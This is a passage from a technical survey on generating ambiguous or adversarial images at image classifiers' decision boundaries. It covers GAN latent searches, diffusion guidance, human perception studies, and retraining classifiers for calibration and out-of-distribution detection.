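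The same two measurements, entropy and distance from the training data, could sort GASTeN's boundary images. When entropy is high, a small distance suggests a truly ambiguous digit, and a large one suggests noise or an adversarial pattern. This would work best with a classifier trained on some ambiguous digits, as the classifiers in this experiment were.

### What people see when two networks disagree

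Networks can disagree about images in which people see nothing at all. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that one network confidently labels as one digit and another network confidently labels as a different one. For threes and sevens, the search maximises

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(3\mid x),\; p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two networks' scores. This is high only if network A is sure of a three and network B of a seven. The attraction is that at least one network must be wrong, whatever the image shows, so the search needs no true label.

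Golan and colleagues used nine models of digit recognition and started each search for an image from random noise. They showed 30 people 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. People rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, using a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could say that an image contained two digits, or none.

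When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people, even if one network had also been trained on non-digit images. When one of the two was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like instead of only how to tell digits apart, people usually saw a clear digit that matched the label the generative model assigned. The best generative model predicted people's ratings better than any ordinary classifier did. But none of the nine models predicted them as well as the average ratings of other people did, and on ordinary MNIST digits the ordinary classifiers did better.

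An image that half of AmbiGAN's networks classify as an eight and the other half as a nine is a controversial stimulus in this sense. But AmbiGAN's discriminator requires its images to resemble real digits, so they are not random patterns. This search had no such requirement, and the experiment is best read as a warning that networks can disagree confidently about images that don't look realistic.

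### Twenty thousand digits and about six answers each

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, made more realistic images than earlier work had and ran the largest human test of such images. Using a diffusion model trained on MNIST, they steered half of the 20,000 images toward equal scores for two chosen digits from a single classifier, as in GASTeN, and the other half toward confident but conflicting answers from two classifiers, as in Golan and colleagues. An extra network, trained on people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?", helped keep the images legible.

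They recruited 400 people online and asked each to name the digit in 500 images. They excluded 154 who failed too many easy checks, leaving 246 people and 116,715 answers. An image counted as a success if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. It counted as biased if the answers were within the intended pair but nearly all were for one digit. All other images counted as failures.

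Successes and biased images made up nearly 80% of the total, so people usually saw one of the intended digits. More than half of the images produced some disagreement. The success rate varied greatly between pairs of digits. It was over 35% for one and seven, one and two, and four and nine, but under 3% for one and eight, two and nine, and seven and eight. A generator trained on one of the latter pairs may well produce many boundary images, but hardly any that people disagree about.

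The success rates are probably too high. Each image received about six answers on average, so a single dissenting answer is enough to reach the 10% threshold. If 95% of people would read an image as a nine and 5% as a four, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of six people says "four" and the image counts as a success. With 20 answers per image, the standard error for an evenly split image would fall from 0.20 to 0.11, which would make a stricter threshold practical.

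Images on which two classifiers disagreed divided people more often than images on which one classifier was unsure. This somewhat supports AmbiGAN's approach, since it means that images that divide networks can also be ambiguous to people, provided the images are realistic. The choice of networks also matters. When two networks favoured different digits, people chose the digit favoured by a small VGG network (a standard convolutional design) nearly 60% of the time and the one favoured by a simple fully connected network only about 30% of the time, although both networks were 98% accurate on MNIST. AmbiGAN's 50 networks are convolutional, which should help, but they were trained on far fewer digits.

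The uncertainty in a network's scores for an image can be a very poor guide to how much people disagree about it. For the VGG network, the rank correlation between the entropy of its scores and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08, where 1 would mean both ranked the images in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.74 after the network was trained on people's answers to other images from the experiment. The experiment's design partly explains the low initial correlation, because some of the images were made to give this network near-equal or extreme scores. But about 70% of the images were made without using this network, so the design can't be the whole explanation. The pixels contained the information needed to predict human disagreement, but the network had not learned to use it from ordinary training on MNIST's single labels.

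As with AmbiGAN's mean, an even split between "four" and "nine" in people's answers can have two causes. Each person may be unsure, or each may be certain but read handwriting differently. Wei and colleagues found some of both. People took longer over images that divided the group (a rank correlation of 0.55), which suggests that individuals hesitated. But a network trained further on one person's answers predicted that person about five percentage points better than a network trained on everyone's, and this further training improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. So part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between readers.

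They confirmed this in a laboratory with 18 more people. They used networks fitted to each person to generate images that should make two particular people give different answers. When the two disagreed, they did so in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often than with the original images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the approach to facial expressions, with 22,450 answers from 66 people on 1,678 images, and again proposes that individuals draw the boundaries in different places.

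Nobody has published a comparable test of AmbiGAN's companion datasets, although Teixeira and colleagues suggest validating them, especially the X-rays, with human labels. For the digits and clothing, showing each of 500 images to 20 people would take 10,000 answers, less than a tenth of what Wei and colleagues collected, and would show how many of the images split people's answers almost evenly.

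The X-rays are harder to evaluate because they need radiologists, and radiologists can agree on a wrong diagnosis. When radiologists disagree about a real X-ray, a laboratory test or the patient's later course may show whether there was pneumonia. A generated X-ray has no patient, so a panel can establish at most that the image looks ambiguous to experts.

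## Searching a finished generator instead of training one

GASTeN requires training a new generator for each classifier. An ordinary GAN trained on digits already produces a few that are ambiguous to the classifier, but the latent vectors that produce them are hard to find. A latent search looks for these vectors while keeping the generator and classifier frozen. It generates an image $G(z)$, scores it with the classifier, and adjusts $z$ until the score nears 0.5 or the label changes.

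Each search produces one image, whereas each update in GASTeN changes every image the generator can make. A frozen generator also can't learn to add the noise that de Jong found in some of GASTeN's digits. This protection is incomplete, because a GAN is trained to produce digits only from typical latent vectors. A vector of 100 standard normal numbers nearly always has a length between 8 and 12, and a search that moves to a length of 30 may produce shapes that the discriminator never evaluated. Most methods therefore include some way to keep $z$ close to typical latent vectors.

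The simplest search draws latent vectors at random and keeps the images that score near 0.5. It needs no gradients, and the kept images appear in the same proportions as in the generator's ordinary output. *Bayes-TrEx* reports 12 ambiguous digits among MNIST's 10,000 test images. If a GAN produced them at the same rate, finding one boundary image would take about 830 draws. The 12 were spread over ten pairs of digits, so an image for one chosen pair might take 8,000 draws. That is easy with a small GAN, but the method is impractical for pairs that the classifier hardly ever confuses.

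### The nearest image with a different label

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from a real image and look for the closest latent vector whose image gets another label. Their GAN makes digits from 64 numbers. A GAN has no built-in way to turn an image back into a latent vector, so they train another network, the inverter $I$, to do this. The search then has four steps:

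1. Pass a real digit $x$ through the inverter to get its latent vector $I(x)$.
2. Draw 5,000 latent vectors within a small distance of $I(x)$, generate their images and classify them.
3. If no label has changed, widen the range by 0.01 and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, keep the relabelled image whose latent vector is closest to $I(x)$.

The aim, in symbols, is

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\,\lVert \tilde z - I(x)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

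where $f$ gives the classifier's label. Because the search stops at the first change of label, the result lies just past the decision boundary. Its score need not be very close to 0.5, since a confident classifier's score can go from 0.1 to 0.9 over a short distance.

The search uses only the labels a classifier outputs, so it works on classifiers that have no gradients or whose weights are private. Zhao and colleagues applied it to a random forest of five decision trees, and applied a version for sentences to Google Translate. On digits, the average distance to a changed label was 1.24 for the forest (90.45% accurate) and 1.61 for LeNet, a small convolutional network (98.71%). Across 80 classifiers, more accurate ones tended to have larger distances, and they suggest using the distance to evaluate classifiers without labelled data. That can't work in general, because a classifier that labels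 every image a three never changes its label and would have an infinite distance.

Because the search doesn't use gradients, it has to generate many images. At the published settings, a single result at a distance of 1.61 takes about 160 rounds, or 800,000 images. A faster version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which cuts the time to about a quarter. Random draws also tend to miss the shortest route to the boundary, because almost every direction in 64 dimensions is nearly at right angles to that route. With 5,000 draws per round, the search would typically first cross a flat boundary at about twice its true distance. The reported distances are therefore upper bounds, more useful for comparing classifiers than as absolute figures.

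In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged that 88% of the images made to fool the forest and 71% of those made to fool LeNet looked handwritten. It is less clear whether the images kept their original class. Zhao and colleagues assume that small changes preserve the class, but acknowledge that larger ones can alter it. In their experiment with 64-pixel photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the classifier's label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening the roof or narrowing the building, so some of those pictures may actually show towers.

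### Does the search confuse people as well?

A latent search can also use a genetic algorithm instead of drawing all its candidates at random. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) gives the fuller account of SINVAD, which does this with the latent vectors of a variational autoencoder. SINVAD starts with random variations of one image's latent vector, rejects those whose images keep the original label, and combines the remaining ones closest to the starting vector, so it ends just past the boundary, as Zhao's search does.

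For the finished digits, the classifier's top two scores differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test digits. For clothing, the gap was 0.13, compared with 0.92 for the test set. For ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels, the gaps were 0.04 and 0.20. The classifier's top two scores were already close for many ordinary photographs of that size, so the search had to narrow the gap less.

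Kang and colleagues then tested whether the images also confuse people. From each of 100 real digits, they made three boundary images between the same two classes, one by latent search and two by methods that change pixels directly. About 300 people rated how much the original and each boundary image resembled each class, using a five-point scale. The latent-search image was the most confusing of the four in 55% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. For handwritten letters, the figure was 58%.

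The latent search has a modest advantage. For digits, a random image from it would be rated more confusing than a random image from the better pixel method about 63% of the time. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the search being confined to realistic images, so that it has to change what the image shows. This is only partly true when the search covers 400 latent numbers for an image of 784 pixels, because that leaves plenty of room for changes that affect the classifier but not people.

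### Optimising the latent vector of a conditional GAN

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, begin with no real image. They train an AC-GAN, give it a label such as "three", draw a random latent vector $z^0$, and adjust it until the target classifier sees something other than a three. *AT-GAN* (2019) sets out their loss, which in simplified notation is

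$$L(z) = \lambda_1\,R(z) \;-\; \lambda_2\log c_a(x) \;-\; \log\max_{k\neq a} f_k(x), \qquad x = G(z,a)$$

Here $a$ is the intended class, $f_k$ is the target classifier's score for class $k$, and $c_a$ is a second classifier's score for the intended class. An AC-GAN already trains this second classifier as part of its discriminator. The first term, $R(z)$, penalises a latent number only if it moves more than a small distance from its starting value. The second term falls as the second classifier's score for a three rises, and the last falls as the target classifier's score for some other digit rises.

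The method therefore looks for an image on which two classifiers confidently disagree, as Golan and colleagues did, but searches within a GAN's output. The second classifier stands in for a human judge, and it can be wrong too. *AT-GAN* points out that an image can satisfy the second classifier without looking realistic to people, so the method still needs human evaluation. *AT-GAN* instead trains a generator to produce misclassified images.

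Song and colleagues did have people check the images, and the checkers judged them to be legitimate and to belong to the intended class. The images of digits, faces and house numbers fooled classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, including some with mathematical guarantees of robustness. As with the classifier that Dunn and colleagues attacked, those guarantees don't cover images made from scratch.

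The same approach could produce boundary images if the last term measured how far the two class scores are from being equal. The second term would then have to be removed, because it penalises any three that starts to look like an eight. An auditor should also avoid the variant that adds a small trainable pattern of noise to the generated image. The noise gives the search more freedom, but it again lets the search change the score through pixel changes that people don't notice.

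### Sampling images with a stated score

An optimiser looks for any image that meets the target, and may return an odd one. *Bayes-TrEx* instead samples images in proportion to how common they are among those with the required score. In a two-class version, the distribution of latent vectors is

$$p(z\mid \text{score near }0.5) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(C(G(z))-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

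where $p(z)$ is the ordinary distribution of latent vectors and $\sigma = 0.05$. The first factor favours typical latent vectors and the second favours scores near 0.5. This is what an ideal generator would produce under GASTeNv2's Gaussian loss with $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0025$, with the GAN's output in place of the real data. In principle, then, sampling reaches directly what GASTeNv2's training only approximates.

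To target one pair of classes out of ten, the method replaces the single score with two quantities. The first is the difference between the pair's scores, which should be 0. The second is the margin between the lower of those scores and the highest score among the other classes, which should be 0.5. An image meets both targets only when the classifier gives each class in the pair a score of 0.5.

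The sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the distribution to propose each move through the latent space. It then accepts or rejects the move so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Computing the slope requires gradients from both the generator and the classifier. CLEVR's rendered scenes provide no gradient, so the researchers used a slower method based on random steps.

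When a variational autoencoder generated the images, the sampled digits between one and seven scored an average of 0.49 for each class, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. The method found ambiguous clothing images for 28 pairs of classes, compared with 12 in the test set. It found no ambiguous digits between zero and seven. It can also target unequal scores, which shows how images change from one class to another. For example, the lower loop of an eight gradually shrinks to a stroke as the digit becomes a nine.

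The search rarely succeeded with the more realistic GAN. One likely reason is that the sigmoid is nearly flat at confident scores, which is also a problem in GASTeN's training. If a digit scores 0.999, the slope of the log of the second factor with respect to the classifier's raw output is about 0.2, and at 0.9999 it is 0.02. The sampler then has almost no gradient to follow, even though such a digit is $e^{50}$ times less favoured than one on the boundary. If only one digit in 8,000 is ambiguous for a given pair, 2,000 steps can easily miss them all.

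The researchers' purposely ambivalent classifier did not test this, because it split its score on every digit. Training a classifier to split its score on only one rare style of digit would be a harder and more informative test. On CLEVR, the method found no ambiguous scenes, even though the classifier was only about 60% accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier was overconfident.

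One experiment shows the benefit of keeping the generator fixed, because the researchers could use the same GAN to compare two classifiers. Both were trained on photographs of house numbers and then applied to MNIST, but one had also adapted to unlabelled MNIST digits, which raised its accuracy from 61% to 71%. For each classifier, the researchers sampled digits it was nearly certain about and labelled ten per class by hand. The adapted classifier was right on 72% of its set, and the other was right on 80% of its own. The researchers interpreted this as overconfidence in the adapted classifier, but with 100 images per set, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

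### Mixing styles towards the nearest rival

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use StyleGAN, which offers finer control than a single latent vector. It first converts the random numbers into several layers of new ones, each of which affects a different level of detail. In the version they use for most datasets, the first three layers mainly set shape and viewpoint, the next four set texture and finer structure, and the last mostly set colour. Their tool, Mimicry, searches for the boundary as follows:

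1. Generate an image of a chosen class, such as a five, and start again if the classifier doesn't label it a five.
2. Find the class with the second-highest score, say six, and generate an image of it.
3. Mix the two images' layers, with a separate weight for each layer. If $w_0$ and $w_g$ hold the layers of the five and the six, the mixture is $\kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa)w_g$.
4. Let a genetic algorithm improve the weights $\kappa$, favouring mixtures with nearly equal scores and sets of weights that differ from earlier ones.

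The measure of equality is $|f_a - f_b|/(f_a+f_b)$, so lower values mean more similar scores, although the accompanying description says the opposite. Because it compares only these two scores, it is zero whenever they tie, even if a third class has most of the score. Mimicry can guard against this by switching to another rival class during the search when the classifier's scores suggest that class's boundary is closer.

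Mimicry needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, and is allowed 15,000 classifier predictions per image. Weißl and colleagues tested it on five datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, against SINVAD and DeepJanus, a tool that moves control points along a digit's outline. Mimicry's images were generally closest to the decision boundary, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST was not statistically significant. On ImageNet, the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two for 59% of SINVAD's images, compared with 7% of Mimicry's.

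They also asked about 20 people per dataset which classes they could recognise in the images.

| Dataset | Original class recognised | Rival class recognised | Any class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| House numbers | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 19% | 6% | 71% |

On MNIST digits, people's answers split almost evenly between the two classes, as hoped. On small photographs, the classifier scores the two classes nearly equally, but people hardly ever see the rival class. On ImageNet, people usually see neither class. The percentages come from only ten images per dataset and method, so small differences mean little, but the decline from MNIST to ImageNet is large.

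It is hard to say how much of Mimicry's advantage over SINVAD comes from its search, because it also has a stronger generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) raises this problem for comparisons between such tools in general, since they differ in their search algorithms, training and tuning as well as their generative models. Running both searches on the same StyleGAN would separate the two effects.

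*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces LATTE, another gradient-free search method. It moves from one starting image towards examples of several other classes, not just the nearest competing class. In tests on five datasets and ten classifiers, it exposed more faults and more varied behaviour than earlier latent searches, and many of its images stayed close to their starting points.

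### When training pays off

The choice between the two routes depends mostly on how many images are needed and for how many classifiers.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the classifier | Cost of an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASTeN | Generator's weights | Gradients | One pass, after training for this classifier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Latent vector near a real image | Labels | Roughly 200,000 to 800,000 generated images |
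| Kang and colleagues | Latent vector near a real image | Labels | About 3 seconds for a digit |
| *Bayes-TrEx* | Latent vector, by sampling | Gradients | 1.2 seconds per digit sampled |
| Weißl and colleagues | Mixture of style layers | Scores | 79 seconds for a digit, 413 for an ImageNet photograph |

The first figure for Zhao's search is an estimate based on its settings. The three-second figure is Weißl and colleagues' measurement of SINVAD, scaled to 15,000 predictions. The timings come from different hardware, so only large differences matter.

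If GASTeN takes an hour to train, it is faster overall than Mimicry after 46 digits and faster than *Bayes-TrEx* after about 3,000. Mimicry would need almost two weeks to make the 15,000 images that Gomes and colleagues generated for each classifier. But GASTeN's settings also need tuning, and de Jong gave each of his automatic searches 80 hours, in which Mimicry could make about 3,600 digits. A new classifier would probably require much of GASTeN's work again, while a latent search can start at once with the same generator.

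Diversity is harder to compare because nobody has measured it for both methods on the same classifier. Independent searches can't suffer mode collapse as a generator can, although they may all end at the same easily reached part of the decision boundary. Successive samples in *Bayes-TrEx* resemble one another, so 2,000 of them vary less than 2,000 independent images would. No latent search can find a kind of digit that the generator never learned to produce. GASTeN can in principle move beyond its original range because its weights change, but those changes can also make it produce noise.

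### Guiding each denoising step

A third option is to use a diffusion model as the generator. It removes noise over many steps, so the classifier can influence the image as it forms, without changes to either model.

At step $t$, the model's network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$. Ordinary classifier guidance, as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) sets it out, modifies the prediction to favour class $y$:

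$$\epsilon'_\theta(x_t,t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 0 when the image is almost all noise and near 1 when it is almost clean, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Removing the modified noise moves the image in the direction that raises the classifier's score for $y$.

To reach a boundary, the guidance has to favour two classes at once. With the half-and-half target $B$ for classes $a$ and $b$, the direction that lowers the divergence is

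$$-\nabla\,\text{KL}(B\,\|\,f) = \tfrac12\nabla\log f_a + \tfrac12\nabla\log f_b$$

which is the average of the ordinary guidance for each class. The two balance automatically. Suppose that there are only two classes and that the unfinished image scores 0.9 for Labrador and 0.1 for golden retriever. Measured on the difference between the raw outputs, the pull towards golden retriever is 0.45 and the pull towards Labrador is 0.05. At equal scores both are 0.25 and cancel, leaving the diffusion model to improve the image's appearance.

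*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly combines guidance towards two classes on ImageNet. The goal is to generate rare images, not to equalize the scores, and the paper reports varied images with properties of both classes.

Ordinary guidance has a drawback for auditing. The classifier has to score images that are still mostly noise, so *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook account, specifies a separate classifier trained on noisy inputs. An auditor can't retrain the classifier for this purpose without changing what is under study. Gomes and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the finished image at every step. Their poster shows the procedure for Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image, $z_t$, and then decodes it:

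1. Predict the noise in $z_t$, using the text prompt.
2. Subtract all of it at once to estimate the finished compressed image, and decode that into pixels.
3. Score the estimate with the frozen classifier and calculate its divergence from the half-and-half target.
4. Work out how $z_t$ should change to lower the divergence, and adjust the denoising step accordingly.

In the early steps the estimate is blurry, so the classifier's score for it means little. As the image clears, the estimate becomes more like the classifier's training images.

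*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a classifier's probabilities are nearly correct but its guidance is ineffective. It also proves that accurate probabilities are enough for effective guidance when the classifier is suitably smooth. Smoothness matters because guidance uses the slope of the classifier's score, and a score with tiny, steep ripples can be right to within 0.001 everywhere and still point in the wrong direction. Adversarial examples exploit steep directions like these in image classifiers, so guided diffusion may bring a score to 0.5 through fine patterns that the viewer can't see.

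Strong guidance also reduces variety, according to *Generative Models*. If the procedure worked perfectly, a two-class image with score $s$ would appear in proportion to its usual frequency times $(4s(1-s))^{\lambda/2}$. For a score of 0.99, the factor is 0.04 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.0016 at $\lambda = 4$. If one image in a hundred is ambiguous and the rest score 0.99, ambiguous images make up about 20% of the output at $\lambda = 2$ and 87% at $\lambda = 4$. The ambiguous images would keep their variety, as with the ideal generator, but whether they do under actual guidance has to be tested.

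### Golden retrievers and Labradors

*Stress Testing the Decision Boundaries of Image Classifiers via Latent Diffusion* is the most direct successor to GASTeN on photographs. Gomes's May 2026 slides list it as submitted to the journal *Machine Learning*, with seven authors from the groups in Porto and Leiden. It combines Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the guidance described above to study a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using golden retriever and Labrador retriever as the example pair.

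The poster reports 98% accuracy for its classifier, while the network that Weißl and colleagues tested on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was 81.6% accurate. The scores in the poster's examples cover five dog breeds and add up to 1, so the classifier probably distinguishes only those five. The task is therefore closer to the two-class experiments than you would expect from the name ImageNet.

The public results so far only illustrate the method. One image scores 0.48 and 0.42 for the two retrievers, which shows that the guidance can get close to the boundary. The poster and slides don't report a success rate, a measure of realism, the time per image or any human judgements. Stable Diffusion may well produce a few similarly ambiguous dogs from a prompt alone, so without an unguided comparison it is unclear how much the guidance contributes.

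The next stage of the project is to group the images and explain what they have in common. The slides mark this part as work in progress and give "puppies" as an example of a group the analysis might report. Photographs are useful here because they can vary in more ways than digits. A digit can vary in its strokes, thickness and slant, while a photograph of a dog can vary in the dog's age, coat and pose and in the background, any of which could bring two breeds' scores together. A finding about puppies would be easy to test with real photographs, and dog owners could say whether they also find young retrievers hard to tell apart.

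Gomes acknowledges that a poorly chosen definition of stress can lead to wrong findings or missed failures, that synthetic images may introduce new biases, and that the procedure takes substantial resources to implement.

### Other handles on a diffusion model

Diffusion models have more inputs to adjust than a GAN's single latent vector. *SD-NAE* keeps Stable Diffusion's random input fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent the class word in the prompt, following the target classifier's gradient until the classifier makes a mistake. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) avoids retraining a large pretrained model by attaching a small control network to it, but must optimise that network afresh for each test image.

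Other methods start from a real photograph. LDCE, by Schrodi and colleagues, looks for the smallest meaningful change to the photograph that alters a classifier's answer, such as from one species of flower to another. This is similar to what Zhao and colleagues did with digits, and the result should also lie near the boundary between the two classes. Augustin (2024) observes in *DiG IN* that finding such a change is very similar to finding an adversarial example, which is why these methods rely on a generative model to keep the change visible.

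Diffusion models can also be trained to produce misclassified images directly. Beerens, Higham and Higham do this in *Deceptive Diffusion*, and their model can generate any number of these images without starting from particular test images. As with GASTeN, the trained model is specific to the errors it was trained on.

A GAN trained on 28-pixel images can generate only the ten classes in its dataset. A pretrained diffusion model already covers thousands of subjects, so an auditor can choose two breeds and a prompt without collecting images or training a generator. But its images are much more varied than the classifier's training set. A retriever in the style of a studio portrait or an illustration might score 0.5 because the style differs from the training images, even if people can easily recognize the breed. To check for this, the auditor can run the classifier on unguided images of each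 breed from the same model. If its accuracy falls well below 98%, some of the uncertainty in the guided images probably comes from the generator's style rather than similarity between the breeds.

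## Training the classifier on the generated images

Retraining a classifier on the images that confuse it might repair the weaknesses those images expose. Some researchers retrain once, on a finished set of images, while others alternate between updating the generator and the classifier. Both approaches require a label for every generated image.

An unrestricted adversarial example is easy to label because the generator was given the intended class. If a conditional GAN received the label "shirt" and the classifier predicted "coat", the image enters the training set as a shirt. This works only if the image really shows a shirt, and the intended label was doubtful for a fifth of the digits that Dunn and colleagues tested. GASTeN's generator receives no label, so its boundary images have no intended label.

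### One digit between five and three

Suppose a classifier of fives and threes gives a generated digit a score of $s = 0.5$ for five. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a target $t$, the slope of the loss with respect to the classifier's raw output is $s - t$, so the gap between score and target sets both the direction and the strength of the correction.

| Label | Target for five | Slope | Effect on the score |
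|---|---|---|---|
| "Five" | 1 | −0.5 | Rises towards 1 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0 | Stays at 0.5 |
| 14 of 20 people say "five" | 0.7 | −0.2 | Rises towards 0.7 |
| "Decline to answer" | A third output | See below | Falls for both digits |

A generated image that the classifier scores at 0.5 between three and five should be labelled "five" if people easily read it as a five and only faint noise lowered its score. Training on that label also raises the "five" scores of similar images, which shifts the decision boundary towards the threes. If the digit is truly ambiguous, labelling it "five" trains the classifier to be overconfident.

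Labeling a generated image as an even split between the two classes barely changes the classifier, because its score already matches that target. The label only helps hold the score near 0.5 when training on other images would move it away. If the image is a legible five with noise, the label preserves the classifier's error of scoring it as ambiguous.

People's answers are more informative. Wei and colleagues trained a network on such answers, and it became much better at predicting which other digits people disagree on.

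The classifier needs a third output to decline an image. If its scores are 0.48 for five, 0.48 for three and 0.04 for declining, the slopes of the loss are 0.48, 0.48 and −0.96, so training lowers both digits' scores and raises the third. Declining suits a system that passes difficult images to a person, but it discards the information that the digit is a five or a three, and the classifier may start to decline legible fives that resemble the generated images.

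### Lower scores or a different boundary

Several methods train the classifier to give every class the same score on generated images, by adding the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to its loss. An idealised classifier shows what this does. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, $K$ the number of classes and $\beta$ the weight on the divergence. At each image, the loss is a cross-entropy with two competing targets, and the best score is their weighted average:

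$$s_k^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\eta_k(x) + \beta\,p_g(x)/K}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \beta\,p_g(x)}$$

The second part of the numerator is the same for every class, so wherever real images occur, the most probable class keeps the highest score. In this ideal case, uniform targets lower the scores without moving the boundary. In a real network, the boundary may also move because the network applies the same weights to all images, but nothing in the uniform target makes that movement an improvement.

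Intended labels can move the boundary even in the ideal case, because they replace $1/K$ with the share of generated images at $x$ that have label $k$. Where real images are scarce, this helps if the intended labels are more accurate than what the classifier has learned and hurts if they are less accurate.

The formula also shows why uniform targets are wrong for images between two classes. Suppose half of readers call a digit a five and the other half call it a three. If such digits are 50 times as common among the generated images as among the real ones, and $\beta = 1$, a ten-class classifier's best score for five is $(0.5 + 50 \times 0.1)/51 \approx 0.108$, and the same for three. Each of the other eight digits gets 0.098, so zero scores almost as high as five even though no reader calls the image a zero. The half-and-half target from earlier would give five and three 0.5 each.

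A score of 0.5 for each class makes sense for a shoe, but not for a legible black four on a white background, although both lie outside the training data. With only two classes, a shoe and an ambiguous digit have the same target, 0.5, so we can't tell them apart from the score.

### Learning to be unsure

The method in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. The generator's loss, described earlier, rewards realistic images with even scores. The classifier's loss is

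$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}[-\log f_y(x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{KL}(U\,\|\,f(G(z)))\big]$$

Generator and classifier both lower the KL term, so on that term they cooperate. A generator that succeeds makes images that already have even scores, and the classifier learns nothing new from those. Its useful training images must be the ones that fall short of the generator's goal. (The paper states that the procedure must converge because the objective always falls, but the discriminator's updates raise it.)

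Lee and colleagues trained 13-layer VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. To test how well the networks detected unfamiliar inputs, they set a threshold on the highest class score so that 95% of ordinary test images passed, then measured how many scene photographs from another dataset, LSUN, fell below it. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

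| Measure (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, joint training | House numbers, ordinary training | House numbers, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.14 | 81.39 | 93.82 | 93.81 |
| LSUN photographs detected | 14.0 | 39.1 | 46.3 | 98.9 |
| Calibration error | 18.45 | 14.62 | 5.30 | 5.13 |
| Calibration error after rescaling | 7.07 | 6.19 | 2.80 | 1.39 |

Joint training mainly improved detection. It hardly changed accuracy, and it improved calibration less than rescaling the raw outputs, which needs no generator.

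The detection figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to tune the weight $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, and reported the best test result. An auditor would not have samples of unanticipated inputs. Still, the generator did better than a poor choice of real outliers. When the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with house numbers as the outliers, it detected only 10.5% of LSUN photographs, compared with 14.0% after ordinary training.

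Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, tested the same joint loss on images of road users from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They redesigned the generator and discriminator because training was unstable. Accuracy fell from 94.09% to 93.30% on KITTI and rose from 88.56% to 88.85% on nuScenes. The area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) for picking out road users mixed with ImageNet photographs rose from 0.62 to 0.79 on KITTI and from 0.65 to 0.75 on nuScenes.

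They got a larger gain on this measure without generated images, by comparing an ordinary network's raw outputs for an image with the average outputs for its predicted class. That gave 0.81 and 0.89, and adding joint training raised these to 0.90 and 0.92. On the reverse measure, which treats the ImageNet photographs as the class to find, joint training with plain scores did best. But the jointly trained network still classified a horse-drawn carriage from Vienna as a car, with a high certainty score.

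*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* gives one reason why such mistakes persist. Its classifiers separated two clusters of points in a plane and learned to assign low confidence to outliers placed close around them, but they remained highly confident about many points farther away. Far from the data, the raw outputs of a common type of network grow in proportion to distance, so one class's output usually outgrows the others and its score approaches 1. Pixel values are bounded, so this argument doesn't directly carry over to images.

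On the same two-dimensional data, a GAN trained jointly with the classifier produced outliers along only part of the data's edge. Lee and colleagues had shown better coverage, but they had first trained their classifier to give uncertain predictions for outliers in that region, so their generator was trained with a classifier that already identified where the outliers should be.

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers* recommends an extra "reject" class instead of uniform targets, and this worked well on the paper's points. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers. Their reject class detected 0.0% of LSUN photographs, compared with 10.5% for uniform targets. A network can learn to put house numbers in the reject class by learning what they look like, so the class probably works only when the outliers surround the data. Current generators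 don't reliably produce such outliers.

### Searching for confident mistakes

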